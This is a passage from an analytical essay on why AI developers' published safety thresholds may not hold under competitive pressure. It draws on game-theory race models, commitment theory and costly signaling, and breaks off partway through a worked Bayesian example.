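# Credibility of AI developers' safety thresholds under competitive pressure

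## What a published safety threshold promises

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, followed by Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies. Their models write software and answer expert questions in science, and the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Since 2023, many of these companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

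Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company names in advance and that trigger a required response once a model reaches them. Usually the response is to add safeguards, such as limits on who can use the model, monitoring of what they do with it, or protection against theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). If the company cannot make the safeguards good enough, it may have to stop. Stopping while rivals carry on could be very expensive, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether the company would keep its promise.

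### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. It worked with Anthropic on the first framework, which Anthropic published that September (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). OpenAI followed in December because, it said, it was becoming more careful as its systems got closer to artificial general intelligence, above all about catastrophic risk (OpenAI, 2023).

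The researcher Holden Karnofsky later gave these policies a general form, the if-then commitment, which Zhang and colleagues quote: "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Such commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky also expected voluntary policies to serve as prototypes for regulation. An if-then commitment is a kind of pre-commitment, a promise made in advance to limit one's later choices. Making the promise in advance also makes it easy to sign, because a company that thinks capability X is years away gives up nothing today.

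Many supporters hoped for a "race to the top", in which one developer would publish strict thresholds and rivals that also wanted to look responsible would match or exceed them, raising standards across the industry. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that public grades could encourage this.

AI developers have borrowed some ideas from each other's safety frameworks. OpenAI, for instance, acknowledges in the footnotes of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But borrowing a document's structure is easy, and is weak evidence that a company would also copy a rival's restraint.

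### The Seoul commitments and the number of frameworks today

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments. Four more joined later. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot bring the risks below its thresholds.

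Read literally, that is a promise to stop, but the companies kept a good deal of control over when it applies. Each company writes its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. The signatories also noted that their approaches might change as the science did, and said they would explain any changes publicly. The text contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and several signatories never published a framework.

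Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert assessment backed by some thirty governments, reports that the number had more than doubled that year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which an expert panel graded nine leading developers on evidence up to June 2026, credits five with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France had none.

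Publishing a safety framework is a weaker commitment than promising to halt deployment or development. METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included a procedure for updating the policy.

### The five parts of an if-then commitment

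A developer making an if-then commitment must settle five things: the trigger, the test that detects it, the required response, who decides, and how the policy can be changed. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is a useful example because it covers all five in some detail.

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it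 enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without a human when connected to the right equipment. In self-improvement, a model is High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of full automation would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

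OpenAI defines its safety thresholds in words, so it has to turn them into measurements. Before release, it runs every covered model through automated tests that approximate the ability in question. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the written threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since a determined attacker might find a way around refusals, and they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous behavior. OpenAI bases a finding that a model has reached a threshold on the scores and also on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

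For a High model, OpenAI must apply security controls during development and, in general, have safeguards in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For self-improvement, the specific guideline at the High level requires only security controls. For a Critical model, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, so the instruction in all three areas was to "halt further development" until it had. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

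*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes the phrase "sufficiently minimize". It argues that OpenAI gave no level of assurance that its safeguards had to meet, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI did publish examples of safeguards and of ways to measure them, such as how often testers trick the model into helping, but it called the examples illustrative. The objection seems at least partly right, because if the company also judges what is sufficient, its promise rules out only releases that it would itself admit were unsafe.

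That makes the fourth part, the person who decides, more important than it may look. A committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation; OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". Only the board of directors is above the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI take away leadership's power to override the advisory group.

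OpenAI has since added safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. The advisory group and the board committee were still in place in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Finally, OpenAI's framework sets out how it can be changed. OpenAI calls it a living document and promises to review it at least once a year. Proposed changes go to the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation and then through the same process as any other decision, so the CEO can move the threshold that is supposed to constrain the CEO. The board could reverse the change, but the rule doesn't require a waiting period or outside approval. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them.

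Developers often revise their safety policies. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework in *Path to Astra* to designate a model Critical for the first time, based on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

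Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold. One set in 2023 may measure the wrong ability by 2026, and Alaga and colleagues count regular updating in a framework's favor. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment, particularly when the change comes just as a model is approaching the threshold.

### Level, sincerity and credibility

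People who argue about safety frameworks are often asking different questions. Some want to know whether a threshold sits at the right level. That is mostly a matter for biologists, security experts and people who study risk, and a company could keep a badly chosen threshold to the letter and still release something dangerous. Alaga and colleagues separate this question, whether a framework would work if the company adhered to it, from the question of whether the company will adhere. (Confusingly for present purposes, they use the word "credibility" for part of the former.)

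Others want to know whether the company is sincere. Sincerity is hard to observe, and it is only a partial guide to whether the company will keep its promise. An executive who meant the promise in 2025 may face a cash shortage in 2027, or may have left. The company may also keep a promise its executives never meant, if the law or its customers would punish a breach.

A developer's promise is credible if informed observers have reason to expect the developer to keep it when acting on the threshold puts it at a disadvantage, for example when it would have to hold back a finished model for months or halt a training run while a competitor's continues. Credibility is a matter of degree and can vary within a single document. An observer might reasonably trust a company's promise to run its tests but doubt its promise to halt training or withhold a model.

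Observers also need to know what would count as breaking the promise, and most frameworks make this hard to tell. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the documents of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for readers to predict what a company would decide, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54% in the assessment, three times the median.

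Competitive pressure is the main reason to doubt that a developer will keep to its safety threshold when doing so becomes expensive. Rivals that do without a safeguard stand to gain, which gives the developer an incentive to weaken, delay or drop its own. Most obviously, a developer that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that does not. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Jonas Schuett, a specialist in AI governance, that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

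The other is that caution achieves less when nobody else is cautious. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with no protection, a company prevents little harm by holding back its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats this as a coordination problem among the companies, in which each company's safety measures are less effective if the others do not adopt comparable ones. This is probably the more damaging of the two, because it gives a company that wants to break its promise a reason that sounds public-spirited and may be true.

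## Why a promise to stop is hard to keep in a race

A developer gives up little by making a safety promise while the threshold is still far off, but it starts to benefit immediately. Governments may hold back from regulating, and the promise may reassure worried customers and recruits. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer has already had most of these benefits, and keeping the promise will mainly put it at a disadvantage.

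Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it was the best option when it was made but is no longer the best when it has to be carried out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. Its best plan is to announce that it will never build levees there, so that nobody moves in. But if people build houses anyway, the government will do better to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees. Patents raise a similar problem. A government needs to promise inventors a monopoly to get them to invent things, but once an invention exists, the government would gain by letting everyone copy it.

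Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose the same way in future. A policymaker who chooses this way treats people's earlier decisions as settled and ignores that those decisions depended on what people expected. Choosing step by step is as good as the best advance plan only if expectations about later policy don't change what people do earlier, or if the change doesn't affect the result. Otherwise, even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly can end up with a worse result than the best advance plan would give, such as houses built on a flood plain.

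Legislators who put off a law and engineers who join a company because of its safety policy decide before the developer reaches its safety threshold. If they believe its promise to stop there, they give something up for a stop that the developer may later have little reason to make. The promise gets the developer nothing from them if they expect it to carry on past the threshold.

### Binding oneself in advance

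A developer can address this by changing its own incentives before it has to choose. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is his limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take the limit seriously.

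Schelling points out that the seller can undo the bet by finding the third party and paying for a release. This kind of commitment is weak if a release is easy to get. Most safety frameworks leave the release to the developer's own executives and directors.

Developers have mostly staked their reputations instead. Schelling thought this could work and was sometimes the only method available, but observers must be able to see both the promise and the outcome. A published threshold lets them see the promise. To see the outcome, they would need to know how the model performed and what the developer did about it, and the developer controls much of that information. Schelling also advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment, because anyone who wants to back down will look for a new reading of the commitment that seems to permit it. The "holistic judgment" in OpenAI's framework leaves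 plenty of room for such readings.

That advice is harder to follow when a threshold may need correcting. Schelling (1980) acknowledged the tension in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, which includes the bargaining essay. Keeping an escape route seems prudent, but a visible one may make a threat less believable.

Another piece of Schelling's advice seems to have had less influence on safety frameworks. He warned against making everything depend on one critical point, and preferred a series of steps, each small enough that people would expect the party to go through with it. The early steps would then build a record. He applied this to promises as well as threats. Most capability thresholds are large single steps, and a developer may go years without reaching one. If it had to add a little protection with every modest gain in capability, it would have more chances to show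 that it keeps its word, and less to gain from breaking it any one time.

### A condition for one developer

Suppose that a model has reached a threshold and the developer has promised to stop until it has better safeguards. If the developer considers only its own interests, it will keep the promise when

d(P + R) + H ≥ G

Here d is the chance that outsiders catch the developer breaking its promise, P is the penalty it would then face, and R is what it would lose from the damage to its reputation. H is the developer's own share of the harm that stopping would avoid, and G is what it gains by carrying on.

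The harm that falls on the developer, H, is usually a small part of the total harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, because many of the people AI systems could hurt are neither the developer nor its customers. The developer's gain from not stopping, G, includes the sales it would lose during a delay and its position in the race, which can be worth far more than those sales.

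In an invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars, a three-month stop costs the developer 1 a month in lost business, and its lead over its rivals is worth 50. If stopping carries a 1% chance of losing the lead, G is 3 + (1% × 50) = 3.5. If the chance is 10%, G is 3 + (10% × 50) = 8. If d is 0.5, P + R is 8 and H is 1, the left side, d(P + R) + H, is 0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5. The developer therefore keeps its promise in the first case and breaks it in the second. With these numbers, it breaks its promise once the chance of losing the lead passes 4%.

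The only difference between the two cases is that a rival is closer in the second; the developer's executives and safety framework are the same. The promise would hold in the second case only if the chance of detection rose from 50% to almost 88%, or the combined penalty and loss of reputation rose from 8 to 14.

The left side can also shrink. A broken promise may do less damage to a developer's reputation if its rivals have already broken theirs. Reputation matters only to a company that expects to need it later, and a developer may not expect to need it if it thinks the winner of this race will dominate for good. The developer can also amend its policy openly instead of cheating in secret. Everyone then finds out, but there may be no penalty, and the loss of reputation may be modest. If the developer loses 2 in reputation by amending the policy and nothing else, the left side falls to 3,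 and the developer retreats even in the first case.

### How rivals change the choice of safety

Rivals are making the same calculation, so the danger from them is not the fixed number that the condition assumes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

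A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

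s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety, and a greater weight on skill means more.

Information about capability raises the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take risks to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety when the second team is close behind. It chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap between them divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

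| Teams | Weight of skill (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

There are exceptions. Adding teams reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. Full information can also be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

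The result about information complicates the case for having developers publish their test results, which might show a leader how close its rivals are. But each team in this model chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that when two developers can watch and respond to each other over time, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include promises, but it is easy to add one. Suppose two teams that know no capabilities, with e and μ both at 1, promise full safety. Each wins half the time and there are no disasters, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises to two-thirds and its expected payoff to 0.54, while the team that kept its promise gets 0.33. Both teams have this incentive, and if they keep undercutting each other,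 they end up at a safety level of 0.5, where each expects 0.25.

Reducing enmity always helps in the model, and OpenAI's Charter makes a promise that would reduce it. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead 2025). But the promise doesn't specify who decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company in a fierce race might decide that none does.

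The model assumes that one winner takes the whole prize and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, that a disaster is equally bad for every firm. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can attract customers without being in the lead, so the model probably exaggerates the pressure around an ordinary release. It fits better if developers believe that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead.

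### When voluntary commitments survive

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues asked whether developers would keep safety agreements they were free to refuse. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that are doing well instead of calculating the best one. They took the race from an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers choose in every round between safe work, which costs extra, and unsafe work, which is faster. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, but a developer that has cut corners may lose everything.

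Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. If the chance of losing everything is below about 33%, the group is better off when everyone takes the risk. Above about 78%, safe work spreads without help. In between, the group would do better if everyone worked safely, but unsafe work tends to spread.

Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers agree beforehand to work safely. The agreement took effect only if both signed. If a developer signed and then worked unsafely, its partner or an outside institution could punish it by slowing its development, though a partner that did so might also lose some speed. Developers that refused to sign could work unsafely without punishment.

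Voluntary agreements reduced unsafe work in the middle range. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy was to sign, keep the agreement and punish cheats, while working unsafely against anyone who hadn't signed. Punishment had to be effective, because when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that signed and cheated survived. Punishment by an institution produced similar results, and halving the punishment made the agreements less effective in the middle range. Industry structure can also matter. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarizes this research, reports that the conflict between private and group interests is much smaller when some participants have far more connections and influence than others.

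This doesn't show that published safety thresholds will hold, because the agreements in the model were reciprocal and carried a punishment for breaking them. A developer usually publishes its framework alone, and even the joint Seoul commitments set no penalty. In the model, a developer that cuts corners also bears the risk itself, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful than it would have if the harm fell mostly on others.

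*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices earned more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

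The researchers had predicted that a higher limit would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, and the participants weren't running AI companies, so the findings are suggestive at best. They still fit the worry that a developer is most likely to drop a safeguard when it has just seen a rival do without one.

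### "If we stop, less careful firms set the pace"

The most common defense of carrying on is that stopping would only hand the lead to companies that care less about safety. A developer can make this argument while admitting that its own model is dangerous. Anthropic used a version of it in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause.

The argument can be correct for a single developer if its rivals could soon build something equally dangerous and would go ahead whatever it did. Stopping then prevents little harm, so H in the condition above is close to zero. The size of the possible catastrophe doesn't change this, because the developer would suffer it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the fear of coming second keeps everyone racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe is.

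The case for breaking the promise is even stronger if rivals really are less careful. Suppose a developer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe by continuing, but if it stops, its customers and engineers will move to a rival that will add 2 points with their help. Stopping would then increase the overall risk, so even a company that cared only about safety would break its promise.

Every developer can make the same argument. Suppose there are five, and each adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe if it carries on without a new safeguard. The catastrophe would cost each of them $100 billion. A developer that stops alone reduces its own expected loss by $1 billion, which is the value of H in the earlier example. If stopping gives it a 10% chance of losing its lead, the expected cost of stopping is $8 billion, so all five carry on.

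Together, the five companies have created a 5% risk of catastrophe, which has an expected cost of 5 billion to each. If all five had stopped for three months, each would have lost 3 billion in business and none would have fallen behind. Each is therefore 2 billion worse off than if they had all stopped, before counting any harm to the rest of the world. They were right that one company's pause would achieve little. Their collective mistake was to treat the others' decisions as fixed, when those decisions rested on the same argument. Each also sincerely believed it was more careful than average, which cannot be true of all five.

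Even if all five developers agreed to stop, each would still be tempted to carry on. If the other four stopped, the fifth could still earn 3 billion by continuing and would bear only 1 billion of the expected harm. Each would therefore need some reason to trust the rest.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found the same gap in a more detailed model of three developers, each of which bears only part of the danger its speed creates. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to give them the best joint result, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%. The racing figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so none of this is a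 forecast. The more useful result is that if one developer alone slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

That partial response matters because the argument for carrying on assumes that a pause wouldn't affect anybody else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, restraint might make them less likely to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does, when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further. A pause might also persuade a government that the danger is real, since a company that gives up billions of dollars gives stronger evidence than one that publishes a warning.

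In the example of the five developers, suppose q is the chance that one developer's pause leads the other four to stop as well. Pausing reduces that developer's expected harm by 1 + 4q. Its expected loss from pausing is 8 − 5q, which falls as q rises because the developer keeps its lead if the others stop too. If there is no penalty or loss of reputation for carrying on, pausing is worthwhile only if q is at least 78%. If breaking the promise carries the same expected punishment as before, worth 4, q needs to be only a third. So even weak enforcement can make pausing worthwhile for a developer that has only a modest chance of influencing the others.

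But a developer can also influence others by staying in the race. If it falls behind, it may lose influence over industry standards and legislation, and its safety researchers may no longer have the most capable models to study. Suppose its presence at the frontier reduces total risk by 2 points. Stopping would then remove 1 point of risk but add 2, so H becomes −1 and the left side of the condition falls to 3. The developer would break its promise even if its chance of losing the lead were only 1%.

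I don't think there is a general answer to which kind of influence is larger.

How hard a promise to stop is to keep depends on how close the rivals are and whether a government is ready to act, and both can change within months. Outsiders should still be wary of claims that a developer is unusually careful or influential, because most of the evidence comes from the developer itself, which has billions of dollars at stake.

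When a developer wants to abandon a promise to stop, outsiders can ask what has changed since it made the promise. It may have real reasons to reconsider, such as a rival advancing much faster than anyone expected or a government abandoning a law that would have bound every developer. But if the developer already had reckless competitors when it made the promise, the argument for carrying on was just as good then.

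## How the cost of keeping a promise makes it believable

A resolute developer, which would stop at its safety threshold, and an opportunist, which would carry on, both have good reason to promise to stop, because the promise earns them the same goodwill. Economists call such a promise cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. Since both kinds of developer would make the promise, it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

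*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that cheap talk can convey information, but how much depends on how far the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. The regulator can't trust an exact figure, because the developer would understate it. But it can trust a statement that the danger is above or below 0.7. It would respond with restrictions of 0.85 or 0.35, the middle of each range. A developer whose model is at exactly 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 0.7 prefer to report truthfully which side they are on. If the developer wanted restrictions at least 0.25 lower, its statements would give the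 regulator no information about the danger.

A government can therefore believe a developer's warning that foreign hackers are after its models, since both want to stop the hackers. But their interests may differ too much for the government to believe that the developer would give up its lead for safety just because it says so.

### Why the cost has to fall on the insincere

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how education can show employers which applicants are productive when they can't observe this directly, even if it teaches the applicants nothing. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1, and a year of education costs the productive worker 0.5 in effort and money but costs the unproductive worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Productive workers get the education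 because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, while unproductive workers don't because it would cost them 1.5.

Education sorts workers because it is harder for the unproductive ones. If it were equally hard for everyone, either both groups would study or neither would, however high the fees. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on companies' environmental claims, makes a similar distinction. A firm can publish a net-zero pledge whatever its performance, but shutting down a coal boiler requires it to change its operations. A published safety framework looks more like the pledge than the shutdown.

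It is less obvious why stopping should cost an opportunist more, since a three-month delay loses any developer about the same sales. The difference is that a resolute developer also cares about the harm it avoids. Let C be the cost of stopping, B the reputation a developer gains by stopping, and V the value that a resolute developer puts on avoiding the harm. An opportunist stops if B ≥ C, and a resolute developer stops if B + V ≥ C. Stopping separates them only when

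B < C ≤ B + V

If B is $2 billion and V is $3 billion, both developers will stop if stopping costs $1 billion, only the resolute one will stop if it costs $4 billion, and neither will stop if it costs $6 billion. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) stresses in its account of signaling that the net cost is what matters. Even an opportunist would give up $1 billion in sales to gain $2 billion in goodwill, because that is a good investment.

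The condition assumes that both developers gain equally from being trusted. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why this assumption can fail. An aggressive state would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, because trust would give it time to reach a dominant position. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. The same could be true of an opportunist developer that expects to win the AI race for good and needs governments to leave it alone until then. If it values that trust at $6 billion, it too will make the $4 billion stop, and outsiders can no longer use the stop to tell the two developers apart.

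### Four ways to pay

Political scientists encountered this problem when studying threats between states. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilize troops. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) interprets this as the difference between commitment and signaling. Tying hands changes what a leader will later want to do, while a pure sunk cost only reveals what the leader already wants.

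*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether their size depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies all four to AI. It was written for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

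| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Building facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, often bit by bit | None | Continuing to verify how AI systems behave |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

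*Decoding Intentions* defines a costly signal as one for which the sender will lose something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because the sender has already borne those costs and can't recover them by keeping its word. An AI developer that has spent a lot on a testing laboratory, for example, has shown that it cares about testing, or about appearing to, but the laboratory gives it no new reason to hold back a model that fails the tests.

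A signal that relies on installment costs is weaker if the sender can stop incurring them, so the sender may also need to tie its hands, as Quek notes. If a developer promises to devote a tenth of its computing power to safety research every year, for example, outsiders still need some reason to believe that it will keep doing so.

Reducible costs look more useful. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke a promise. Similarly, a developer could leave a deposit with an outside trustee, who would return it only if the developer kept its safety promise. Losing the deposit would add to the penalty in the keep-or-break condition of the previous section. However, Patell and Guest warn that there may be no deposit large enough if the prize for breaking the promise is overwhelming power.

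Quek also tested whether costs persuade people. In four experiments, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With sunk costs, tied hands and installments, only a high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did. Reducible costs helped even when low. People judging a fictional war threat may not think like regulators judging an AI company, and what convinces people is not always good evidence. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but their opponents gave way just as often whether or not a player paid.

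### OpenAI's and Anthropic's early releases

*Decoding Intentions* compares how OpenAI and Anthropic signaled their commitment to safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" that described the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them. Researchers welcomed the document, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. ChatGPT's success had alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to speed up its product reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. The paper counts the revenue that Anthropic might have earned by releasing Claude sooner as an installment cost, and concludes that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

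Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was then on OpenAI's board. That November, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained in an email to colleagues that the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, and had called it dangerous to the company at a time when federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. OpenAI evidently thought its reputation for safety was worth protecting, which is some evidence that a threat to that reputation can influence a developer.

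The comparison also shows that outsiders learn from things a company never meant as a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls these "natural" signals, which an organization gives off through its ordinary activities. They may be more informative than a safety document because the company has less reason to stage them.

Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence about safety thresholds than the paper suggests. Anthropic had not yet published a safety framework, so it had no threshold to respect. A young company with limited computing power might have waited anyway. Most importantly, the delay ended once a rival had released its own model. It showed that Anthropic was willing to let a rival go first, which is easier than holding a model back after a rival has released a similar one.

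### What a kept promise is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how much more we learn about a developer when keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice than when it requires a small one. After a developer keeps a promise, the odds that it is resolute equal the earlier odds multiplied by the chance that a resolute developer would have kept the promise, divided by the chance that an opportunist would have.

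Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be resolute or opportunistic. A resolute developer keeps its promises 95% of the time and breaks the rest through error or under extreme pressure. An opportunist keeps them 90% of the time when doing so takes little sacrifice, and 20% of the time when it takes a large one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values.

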